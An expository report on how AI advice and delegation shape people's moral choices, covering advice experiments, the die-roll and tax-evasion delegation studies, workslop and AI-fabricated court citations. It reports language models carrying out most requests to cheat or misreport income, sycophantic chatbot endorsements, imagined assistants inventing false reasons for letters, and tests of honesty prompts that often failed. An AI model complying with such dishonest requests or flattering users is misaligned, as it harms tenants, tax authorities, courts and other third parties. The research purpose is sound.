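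After a cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured option 5. Thirty cadets changed their answers, and the median choice moved from 2 to 3. A cadet who moved from 2 to 3 gave the advice a weight of (3 − 2) / (5 − 2), or about 0.33. Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 (49%) changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 (48%) advised by the person.

The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their first choice. By the end, about a third of the cadets had chosen an option that protected civilians more than their first choice, and only one had chosen an option that protected them less.

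The experiment can't show whether the first advice wore off, because all the cadets got the two recommendations in the same order and no group went without advice. The second recommendation may have changed their minds again, or it may have given them a respectable reason to go back to what they already believed. Some wrote that their final answer was simply their original one.

The cadets' explanations suggest that many were weighing the question. Some argued that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight. One accepted the case for fewer deaths, but not if all the dead would be civilians. Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Explanations that amounted to following the adviser's orders never exceeded 8%. But Krügel's finding is a reason not to take any of these explanations entirely at face value.

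Resistance isn't always a sign of good judgement either. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) asked 804 people about imaginary cases in which a reliable AI system had detected a suspicious pattern in someone's decisions. In one, a loan manager had rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge had ruled unusually often in favour of claims against polluting companies. Participants rated their support for an investigation or, in the last experiment, a suspension.

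In all three experiments, people were more willing to act on the AI's finding when it suited their politics, regardless of their general view of AI. Effects on trust and perceived fairness were less consistent. Liberals showed the stronger bias in the first two experiments, although Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to. All three samples leaned left. The AI was a pattern detector that gave no arguments for its findings, so a conversation with a chatbot might have different effects.

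This habit gives people some protection against bad advice that offends them, but little against bad advice they like. They will also reject good advice when they need it most. If Farrow is prejudiced against people who have been in debt, an assistant that recommends leniency may seem biased to him, while a sycophantic one will seem sensible.

The evidence that AI advice improves moral judgement is harder to assess. Tossell and colleagues report that in earlier research people sometimes rated an AI's advice as more capable than a human's but still considered humans more trustworthy on moral matters. High ratings are poor evidence that advice is good, because Cheng's participants also gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends.

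What people do after getting advice is better evidence. Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in the conflict. Among those whose AI had criticised their conduct, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed it. So when users are in the wrong, an assistant that disagrees with them can lead to better conduct than a sycophantic one. No group wrote without AI advice, so it isn't clear whether criticism made people more likely to apologise or endorsement made them less likely to.

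### Telling persuasion from deference

A good reason from an assistant may change Farrow's judgement as much as a confident verdict does. To find out which influenced him, an investigator can present the reason and the verdict separately. The verdict is a rating of 30 for the debt. The relevant reason is that the applicant repaid the debt six years ago and has paid her rent on time since. The empty reason is that agents should always consider an applicant's whole financial situation. Each group of agents sees one version, and all the agents can open the applicant's file.

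| What agents see | If the reason persuades them | If they defer to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Move little | Move far |
| Verdict and relevant reason | Move far | Move far |
| Verdict and empty reason | Move little | Move far |
| Relevant reason only | Move far | Move little |

The second row most resembles ordinary use, but it is the only one of the four that can't distinguish the two explanations. For the last group, the investigator can calculate the weight of advice as if the assistant had recommended 30, so that all the results are on the same scale. Real results will probably fall between the two columns, because some agents will defer and others won't, and the averages describe groups rather than individuals.

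Agents who, without opening the file, accept that the debt is repaid also rely on the assistant, but for a fact rather than a moral verdict. The investigator should record who opened the file. If some versions of the advice misstate the repayment, the investigator can also use this record to see whether agents check a fact that their verdict depends on.

A further test uses a second applicant who also has an old debt, but who has never repaid it and still could. Agents who were persuaded by the assistant's reason should now give a higher rating. Those who accepted only its verdict may treat both women alike, because the assistant told them that old debts don't matter much. This follow-up works best without the assistant and some days later, when agents can no longer repeat its wording.

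Evidence that people deferred to an AI does not settle whether they were wrong to do so, as the philosophers' dispute showed. People who are persuaded by reasons can also judge badly. Teng's chatbot was instructed to raise lasting harm and neglected duties when arguing for a stricter rating, and pressure and good motives when arguing for a more lenient one. Each consideration could be relevant, but the chatbot selected which ones people heard. An investigator can test the effect of this selection by adding a group that sees the best reasons on both sides, which is close to what Tossell and colleagues recommend for the design of such advisers. If people who hear only the case for leniency give ratings near 30 and those who hear both sides stay near 60, the selection of reasons explains much of the shift towards leniency.

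## Testing what people ask AI to do on their behalf

Farrow asked the assistant for an opinion about the old debt, but more often he asks it to do something for him. He might tell it to fill a flat by Friday and keep complaints to a minimum, and the assistant might do this by telling lies that he benefits from but neither wrote nor asked for.

A test of delegation has to measure what the person asks for separately from what the AI does, because the AI may refuse a dishonest request or lie while carrying out an innocent one. Like the tests of noticing and advice, it also needs comparison groups, in this case people who do the task themselves and people who delegate it to a human.

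### Delegation between people

Economists first studied this kind of delegation with human agents. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals never had to tell an agent to give nothing, because they could hire one who would do so anyway.

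*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegating also protects the principal from blame. Player A could split 20 points fairly, giving each of four players 5, or unfairly, giving himself and player B 9 each and two receivers 1 each. He could also leave the choice to B, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

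When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the receivers punished mainly B and hardly punished A. About 40% of the Bs made that choice, so delegating earned A an average of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 for being fair. A would have earned 9 by choosing the unfair split himself, but the receivers would have punished him for it. After punishment, delegation was the most profitable option. It was three times as common when receivers could punish as when they couldn't, which is good evidence that people delegate partly to escape punishment, though it doesn't show that they also feel less guilty.

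In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. This shifted some of the blame from A, but less than delegating to a person did. Like the die, an AI system has no points to lose, but people may see it as making a decision, so it is hard to predict from these games how delegating to one would affect blame.

### Four ways to report a die roll

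People can instruct machines in ways that would be odd between people, such as by setting a dial. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these forms of instruction using the die-roll task. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned the reported total in cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

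The first study divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the die rolls directly, and the other three had a simple program report for them. The researchers counted people as honest only if they reported, or asked the program to report, every roll accurately.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Typed in each result | about 95% |
| Program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
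| Program that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| Program given a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the second study, 801 people faced the same conditions but could choose to report for themselves. About half of those with the option delegated, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study. The examples and the dial attracted no more people than the rules did, though Köbis and colleagues had expected them to. Many people took advantage of a vaguer way of asking once they had it, but they apparently didn't delegate in order to get it.

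The 15% figure may partly reflect careless choices, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have been honest 14% of the time, compared with 33% for those who chose a set of examples at random. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the reported totals instead of counting honest participants, but careless choices would raise those totals too. Some people may also have chosen a middle position because they assumed that the experimenters, who had put it on the dial, considered it an acceptable compromise. The results were similar with new labels, which ran from not prioritising profit at all to fully prioritising it, so the original wording probably didn't cause them.

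An investigator can reduce this problem by offering the same number of honest and dishonest options in each form. The investigator should also ask participants to predict what the program will do at the setting they choose. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate sample what to expect from each set of examples, and the most common answers were correct. At the letting agency, the same check would help show whether Farrow failed to notice that "keep complaints to a minimum" would produce false reasons, or foresaw this and used the instruction to ask for lies without saying so.

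### The moral cost of spelling it out

Köbis and colleagues propose that people weigh the money they would gain from cheating against the moral discomfort of asking for it, because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. A person asks for cheating when the gain is greater than the discomfort. Different ways of giving instructions can change the discomfort while leaving the gain the same.

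Suppose a participant can gain 25 cents by having the program report ten sixes. Typing "if the roll is 1, report 6" would trouble her as much as losing 40 cents, so she tells the program to be honest. Turning a dial to "maximize profit" would trouble her only as much as losing 10 cents, so she does that. She wants the money equally in both cases, but the dial gives her moral wiggle room, since she can tell herself that she only set a goal and the program decided how to reach it.

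This explains the large drop in honesty between the rules and the dial, but not the drop between reporting in person and writing rules. Writing a rule means spelling out the lie in full, so it should feel at least as wrong as typing in a false number. Yet honesty fell from about 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected. Handing the act to a program may by itself have made lying feel less wrong. Or it may be easier to decide on a lie once, in advance, than to tell it ten times with the true number on the screen. Testing a group who wrote rules in advance and then had to follow them in person would help separate the two explanations.

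The evidence for moral cost is also indirect, because the researchers inferred the cost from what participants chose. When they asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings, they found no pattern they could interpret clearly.

Some real cases resemble the dial. Köbis and colleagues cite a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into product reviews with specific, false claims. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the seller for this. A user could have asked only for a persuasive review. At the letting agency, the dial would correspond to a slider between "fair to applicants" and "quick to let", and a rule to a box where Farrow had to type "refuse anyone whose pay varies".

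### Asking in plain language

People usually instruct AI assistants in words, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a goal. In the third study, 390 people completed three tasks in random order. They wrote instructions for a human agent, wrote instructions for a chatbot, and reported ten rolls themselves. Afterwards they said which numbers they had intended each agent to report. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions were meant to produce some cheating, roughly the same as with rules and far less than with the dial. There was no reliable evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

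The study doesn't explain why plain language, which allows vagueness, produced so few dishonest requests. Instructions needed only eight characters, so nobody had to go into detail. But participants also did the task themselves, which may have made it awkward to ask an agent to do it differently. Some requests may have been more dishonest than their writers admitted. Human raters judged 40% of the instructions dishonest, mainly because they classified more of them as requests for partial cheating than the writers did.

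The fourth study tested tax evasion, a more familiar kind of dishonesty. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. Each wrote instructions for a human and for a chatbot. On average, they intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and neither human raters nor an AI model could detect it in the wording of the instructions. The analysis covered 695 of the 993 people recruited. Most of those excluded had written instructions that made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task, so the figures describe people who could give a usable instruction.

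Having a machine as the agent made little or no difference to what people asked for in these two studies, but the form of the instruction made a large difference in the first two. Someone who wants to know whether Farrow's assistant encourages dishonest requests should therefore look closely at the boxes, buttons and settings he uses to instruct it.

People can also avoid giving explicit instructions by choosing which agent to use. In a supplementary study, principals saw past reports by several agents and picked an agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. An office could do something similar by trying three AI assistants and keeping the one that objects least.

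### Who carries out the request

The difference between people and machines was much larger on the agent's side. In the die-roll study, 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting the numbers the principal had intended, but about half refused requests to cheat fully by reporting a six every time. Machine agents nearly always complied. The result held when the researchers gave machines the instructions written for people and gave people the instructions written for machines.

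Across the die-roll and tax studies, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. They may have complied less often in the tax task because tax has well-known rules. Humans and models almost always complied with requests for honesty, but their responses to requests for partial cheating were too mixed to support firm conclusions.

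To see what this adds up to, imagine 1,000 principals who each delegate one task:

acts of full cheating = principals × share who request it × share of agents who comply

In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 instructions written for machines (14.1%) asked for full cheating. In the tax study, 76 of 695 (10.9%) did. The table applies these shares to both human and machine agents, since people asked machines for little or no more cheating than they asked of humans. It uses a human compliance rate of 40% for the die-roll task, where about half of the agents refused, and 25% for the tax task.

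| Task | Principals who request full cheating (of 1,000) | Machine agents who comply | Human agents who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 141 | 134 | 56 |
| Tax | 109 | 66 | 27 |

The same requests lead to more than twice as much cheating when the agents are machines. The people making the requests are no less honest with machines, but machine agents carry out many requests that human agents would refuse. The totals exclude partial cheating, which would raise all of them.

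The number of tasks that people delegate also matters. Asking a colleague to lie takes time and some nerve, which limits how often people do it. If machine agents led the same people to delegate twice as many die-roll tasks, the 134 would become 268 even if nobody became more willing to cheat. Köbis and colleagues consider this a separate reason for concern, although they note that machine delegation may also leave more evidence.

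The compliance rates are out of date. The researchers ran the main comparisons in January 2025 on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which came out in 2023 and 2024. Farrow's agency can test its own assistant by giving it a few dozen dishonest instructions like those its staff might write, repeating each several times because the answers vary. The findings about what people request should stay accurate for longer, although people may stop asking for things their assistant always refuses.

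### What prohibitions achieved

The researchers also tested three messages meant to stop the models from complying. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The second said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is a form of dishonesty. The third was a direct prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that users don't see) or at the end of the user's request.

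Without any message, Llama carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three models carried out 98%. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped complying when any of the messages was added, in either position. Llama and the other two models still complied most of the time under five of the six combinations of message and position. Most of their answers became honest only when the direct prohibition was placed at the end of the user's request.

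In the tax task, all four models complied most of the time when there was no message. Putting any of the three messages at the end of the request made most answers honest for every model except Llama. The prohibition again worked best. A specific reminder in the system prompt made no reliable difference.

A firm can easily put one general message about honesty into the system prompt, but that was one of the weaker options. The most effective message named the particular lie and came at the end of the request, where a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it. Software could add such a message automatically, but somebody would still have to write one for each task. The letting agency might add "you are not permitted to give a reason for refusal that is not in the applicant's file", but that wouldn't stop the assistant from telling an applicant that a flat was already let when it was still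 available.

A prohibition also changes only what the assistant does. If the assistant refuses to invent a reason, Farrow may write the false reason himself, or he may reconsider when he has to put it in his own words. A study should follow the case until the letter goes out, because counting the assistant's refusals would not show which he did.

Another option is to let people do the task themselves. In both plain-language studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer this in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest always offering that choice, or making it the default. This might reduce dishonest requests, but the die-roll task took only a few minutes, and Farrow, who has forty refusals to write, may still prefer to delegate.

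### Handing over a hard choice

People may also delegate when they have nothing to gain and neither option is wrong. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments, with 5,639 participants in total, on a real choice between charities. One option gave $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and the other gave $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default, and those who decided for themselves had 20 seconds to switch. The researchers carried out the choice of one participant in ten and paid for the donation themselves.

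Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it and never learn the result. Some could delegate to an AI system and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both. The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. Of those who could delegate to an AI system, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. Framing the choice as which of two donation vouchers to destroy made no reliable difference.

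The second experiment used broader samples from Germany and the United States and varied whether the decision had real consequences. Overall, 27.8% delegated to AI and 18.3% to a person.

| Agent | Delegated a real decision | Delegated a hypothetical decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to AI but less willing to delegate to a person. This is surprising because earlier surveys found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. They may object to it in general but find it convenient when the decision is theirs. The table also shows why asking Farrow what he would do is a poor substitute for watching him. The gap between AI and human agents was 5 percentage points when the questions were hypothetical and 14 when the consequences were real.

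Hüholt and Szech think people talk themselves into trusting the AI system so they can hand over the decision with a clear conscience. All participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to AI gave it an average of 2.81 for real decisions and 2.63 for hypothetical ones. Those who could delegate to a person gave AI an average of 2.47 in both cases. The study assigned participants to groups at random, so existing admiration for AI can't explain the difference.

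The effect is small, however, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. "Inflated" means only that these people thought better of AI than the other groups did. They may have wanted an excuse, as the researchers suggest, or a real decision may have made them think harder about what AI can do. Participants rated AI after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have been defending their choice. To find out whether the opinion or the choice came first, an investigator could ask half the participants for their ratings before they decide.

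The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit both the researchers' account and sincere trust. Of those who delegated to AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Only 27 people delegated to a person, and 4% of them expected a better decision while 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. The researchers had not told participants how the AI system worked. It was a neural network trained on the answers of participants who made the choice themselves, so it imitated people whose judgement the delegators had chosen not to rely on.

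The experiments measure how readily people give up a hard choice. They don't show that delegating the donation was wrong. Both charities do good, no child was worse off because a machine chose between them, and nobody broke an agreed norm. People's readiness to delegate matters more when someone else is entitled to the judgement of the person choosing.

### When the machine only delivers the money

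In most of these experiments, delegating also saved people some effort or spared them a decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman made delegating more work than deciding alone. Participants had $10 to split with a recipient in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants chose to do so.

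Participants who involved ChatGPT transferred significantly less money. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to isolate the effect of seeing the machine as responsible. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. If they were more selfish, they would have given less anyway. But people with a stronger concern for others were more likely to involve it, which makes that explanation less plausible. The moral-cost account predicts this pattern, because someone who doesn't mind keeping the money doesn't need help to feel better about it. A stricter test would assign ChatGPT to half the participants at random and compare how much the two groups give.

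The extra time is relevant to workplaces because convenience can't explain why people chose a slower route to the same transfer. If Farrow uses the assistant to send a two-line refusal that he could type faster himself, he may want to avoid delivering the bad news.

### When delegation does no harm

In other experiments, people behaved as well or better when they acted through an agent. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, put people in groups of six. Each person began with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

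Some groups played for themselves. In others, each person chose one of five programs to play all ten rounds, or set up a program of their own.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Programs people chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Programs people set up | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Few people chose programs that never contributed. By contrast, according to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, the principals in the study by Hamman and colleagues tended to hire the agents that gave away the least. The proposed explanation is that setting up a program in advance commits people to their plan, whereas someone who plays round by round may mean to contribute but stop when the others seem to be holding back.

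The study had too few groups to settle much. If two more of the twelve human groups had reached the target, their success rate would have been 83%, close to that of the programs. Earnings varied more between participants when programs played, so the burden may have been less evenly shared. Most people said they would rather play for themselves next time, despite the programs' better results.

Cooperation in this game is also partly self-interested. If everyone contributes 2 in each round, each person keeps 20. Someone who contributes nothing in a group that misses the target has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which averages out to 4. A careful planner who cares only about money therefore has a reason to help the group succeed. In the die-roll task, the same planner should always report a six.

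Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe experiments by Celso de Melo and others, in which people acted more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them than when they dealt with others directly. People also acted more fairly when they had no machine but had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, which suggests that planning ahead made them fairer, rather than the machine. But planning doesn't always have this effect. In some negotiation experiments, people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person.

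It also matters who chooses to delegate. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals divide money themselves or pass the decision to a human agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. If selfish people prefer to stay in control, delegated decisions may be more generous even though delegating has made nobody kinder. Similarly, an investigator at the letting agency who compared letting agents who like using the assistant with those who avoid it could wrongly conclude that the assistant makes people behave better or worse, when the two groups already differed.

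In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games involving trust, fairness and cooperation, and many could let ChatGPT decide for them. They did so 38% of the time when the other player could respond to their choice to delegate, and 41% when that choice was hidden. The researchers conclude that delegation does not crowd out prosocial behaviour, based on how the other players behaved. Those players treated someone who had chosen to use ChatGPT about as well as someone who had been assigned it at random. This doesn't show that the people who delegated remained as generous as before.

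The other players did react badly to ChatGPT itself. They trusted it 62% of the time, compared with 74% for a human, and offered it less money. So delegating can hurt the principal when others can see it, which may deter some people. Odell doesn't know who wrote her refusal, so Farrow doesn't run that risk.

The experiments therefore conflict less than you would think from their titles. People who delegated behaved worse where they could profit at someone else's expense and leave the dishonest or selfish part unstated. They behaved as well or better where they had to commit to a whole plan and could expect to gain from cooperating. But the studies differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference matters.

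A direct test would use one task and separately vary how people delegate it and whether they will deal with those affected again. For example, a landlord could offer letting agents a bonus for filling a flat by Friday, when the quickest way is to tell slower applicants that it has gone. Each agent would be randomly assigned to write the messages themselves, give the AI assistant a rule to follow, or give it only the deadline. In half the cases, the agents would have to deal with the same applicants again next month, so a lie could hurt them later. If lies occur only when the assistant is given just the deadline, the vague request is the likely cause. If the lies mostly disappear when the applicants will be back, the agents were probably weighing their own interests.

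## Testing what convenience leads people to skip

Suppose Farrow reads a draft refusal closely and sees that the reason in it is false. He knows the applicant should get the true reason, which is in the landlord's emails. Finding it and rewriting the letter would take five minutes, but thirty more letters are waiting, so he sends the draft unchanged.

This is a convenience effect, in which a person knows what he ought to do but takes the easiest path, which leaves it out. Farrow noticed the problem and judged it correctly but didn't act on his judgement. The programmers who missed silent defects mostly didn't know that anything was wrong. The people who set a dial to "maximize profit" stood to gain money from a lie, while Farrow gains only five minutes.

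### Varying the effort

An investigator can isolate the effect of convenience by varying how much work it takes to do the right thing while giving everyone the same information. Suppose each agent gets a batch of refusal letters, some with false reasons. Only half the agents see a note beside each false reason giving the true one, for example that the landlord wanted someone who could move in this week. Every letter has a button for correcting the reason. For half of each group, the button makes the change at once, and for the other half it opens a form that takes four minutes. All the agents try their button on practice letters first, so they know how much work a correction takes. The table gives invented results for the share of false reasons corrected.

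| | One click | Four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Note beside the false reason | 90% | 55% |
| No note | 40% | 30% |

The convenience effect was 35 percentage points, the amount by which the longer form cut corrections among agents who saw the note. When correcting took one click, the note raised corrections by 50 points, which means that many of the agents without it had overlooked the problem. Of the agents who had both the note and the one-click button, 10% still left the lie in, and neither effort nor inattention explains that. They may resemble the choosers in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment who declined to click even though it was free, or they may think a white lie is kinder.

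An agent who sees nothing wrong with the letter hasn't skipped anything he thought he ought to do. Asking him afterwards whether the letter was wrong is risky, since someone who has just sent a false reason may decide it was harmless. It is safer to ask several weeks earlier, in a questionnaire about a range of office practices.

The easy version also mustn't give people more information than the hard one. If only the one-click group saw a truthful sentence ready to insert, it would save them typing but also suggest that somebody expected a correction. Testing forms that take, say, one, four and ten minutes would show how quick the right path has to be for people to take it. Participants should have a normal queue of work during the test, because four minutes are harder to spare at six in the evening than at ten in the morning.

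Skipping something to save effort isn't always wrong. If each true reason took a day to find, Farrow could reasonably send a letter that gave no reason. So the investigator has to decide beforehand how much effort people owe, and research on careless AI work offers a way to do that.

### Work that someone else has to repair

Researchers use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance the task needs. Fortune (2025) quotes a project manager who received some from a supervisor, felt uncomfortable about confronting her, and redid the work instead.

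In *Workslop*, a representative survey of 962 American desk workers, 52.7% said they had sent workslop and 38% said they had received it. Those who had received it in the past month estimated that it took up about 3.3 hours of their time a month. In a separate survey of 1,150 employees, reported in Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026), one in ten said that at least half of the AI-generated work they had sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

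A person who sent workslop once counts towards the 52.7% as much as someone who sends it daily. The figure also doesn't show whether people knew at the time that the work was poor. Sending workslop was more common among those who trusted AI highly, which suggests that some of them hadn't noticed the work's faults. It was also more common among people who had little choice about using AI, whose employers encouraged its use, or who felt unsafe speaking up at work. Some of these people may have known that the work was poor but felt unable to say that the deadline was impossible, so convenience probably explains only part of the problem.

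In *AI Workslop*, the philosopher de Fine Licht (2026) argues that a recipient can't infer laziness from a poor document, because a conscientious worker without enough time or training could have produced the same one. He therefore separates three questions: whether sending the document was wrong, who could have prevented it, and whether anyone deserves blame.

Suppose Farrow hands over a dispute about a broken boiler to his colleague Tranter. An AI assistant summarises the emails, and Farrow saves half an hour by not checking the summary. It leaves out what the landlord promised, so Tranter spends an hour reading the emails himself. On de Fine Licht's account, passing on the unchecked summary is wrong if the burden on Tranter is substantial, Farrow could have prevented it without excessive sacrifice, and it wouldn't have arisen anyway. The last condition would fail if Farrow's own notes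 were usually just as bad. Farrow's saving doesn't cancel Tranter's loss, and wouldn't even if they were equal, because the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce a benefit of the same size.

Sending such work can be permissible if the harm is minor, the sender can't reasonably avoid it, or colleagues have agreed to exchange rough drafts. De Fine Licht thinks sending it can occasionally even be a duty, when nothing less harmful would prevent a serious harm such as severe burnout. But an agreement among colleagues doesn't cover outsiders, such as the tenant with the broken boiler, who never accepted a rough summary. De Fine Licht also doubts that a doctor's exhaustion could justify unreliable clinical notes.

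Managers set the workload and the deadlines, decide whether to reward speed or substance, and choose who gets which task. That last choice matters because someone who doesn't know a subject can't easily tell a good AI summary from a bad one. Workers decide how carefully to check, whether to disclose that they used AI, and how much they leave for others to fix. De Fine Licht concludes that managers will often bear more of the responsibility. Workers may have done something wrong and still not deserve blame, because they had no real alternative or couldn't have known that the work was inadequate. He recommends better workloads, training and safe ways to report unreasonable demands, and would reserve punishment for high-stakes work and for repeatedly and deliberately shifting the burden onto others.

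One weakness of the argument in practice is that nearly everyone in an office can claim to be overloaded, and a heavy month doesn't excuse every skipped five-minute check. An agency could use the effort test here, giving randomly chosen teams an extra hour a week to check AI work. If most of the poor summaries disappeared, workload had been a large part of the cause, and managers would be responsible for fixing it. If the summaries stayed poor, the agency would have to look at training, or at whether people cared.

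When people hide their use of AI, mistakes are harder to fix because recipients don't know what needs checking. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide an unusually public record of skipped checks, because a judge or opposing lawyer can look up every case a filing cites. AI systems sometimes invent cases, including names and quotations. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about these fabrications. The database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*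 (2025). By 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

The count has therefore tripled in less than ten months, but it doesn't measure how often people are careless. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI in that time, and courts have probably become better at spotting fake citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also explains that the database doesn't try to cover every fake citation. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

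Many of these cases aren't convenience effects. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), from the Canadian legal news site Droit-inc, reports 284 Canadian decisions about misuse of AI by early November, 230 of which involved invented cases. In 83% of the decisions that one legal publisher examined, the people at fault were representing themselves. Some may not have known that an AI system can invent a case, or how to look one up. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court has observed that their filings are now better written but contain more fictitious references. The courts must check the references one by one and, like Tranter, do work that somebody else left undone.

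Lawyers have less excuse, and one New York case comes close to a pure convenience effect. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a defence lawyer who filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. Looking up all 60 would have taken two hours, at two minutes each. When the judge ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation. The judge warned him that using AI didn't excuse him from checking, but he then submitted a further brief that cited another invented case. The court found bad faith and entered judgment against his client, and in October 2026 it ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

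Even here there is another possible explanation. The lawyer said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and before the warning he may have persuaded himself that this counted as checking. If so, he was wrong about what he owed the court. That explanation is hard to believe after the warning.

In another New York case, a filed document still contained an AI tool's introduction to its "revised and more coherent version of the text". Reading the page once would have caught it. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, the lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers he hadn't reviewed. He couldn't have known that a sentence needed correcting in a document he hadn't read, so this looks more like inattention, although he had chosen not to read it.

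The most elaborate case began with invented citations in a Cleveland lawyer's brief. A federal court told her to produce four cases that her opponent couldn't find. She submitted 1,395 pages of other case law, and at a hearing she offered three cases with similar names before admitting that she had used AI. The court fined her $7,500. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and for neglecting several clients. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had told a disciplinary hearing she had trouble keeping up with her work. Overwork might explain why she didn't check the brief, but it can't explain why she submitted the 1,395 pages, because admitting the mistake would have taken less effort.

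Judges and their staff have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from made-up people, after a law clerk used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Penalties are often light. In the Canadian figures, 42% of cases ended in a warning, 35% in no recorded sanction and 23% in a severe one. But the rising number of cases doesn't prove that warnings and penalties fail, because AI use has also grown, and without them there might have been even more cases.

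A law firm could test whether making citations easier to check leads its lawyers to check more of them. It would tell all its lawyers that some citations in a draft may be invented. Half would get a draft in which each citation links to a search of a legal database, and half would have to run each search themselves. If the links greatly increase checking, the firm should pay for them before paying for another training course.

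### Apologies and condolences

In most work, effort has no value in itself, and nobody would value Farrow's letters more because he had typed them slowly. Personal messages are different, because part of the point of an apology is that the sender has thought about what he did. Letting an assistant find the words may be harmless, but it can also let him skip working out what he did wrong or avoid the discomfort of admitting it.

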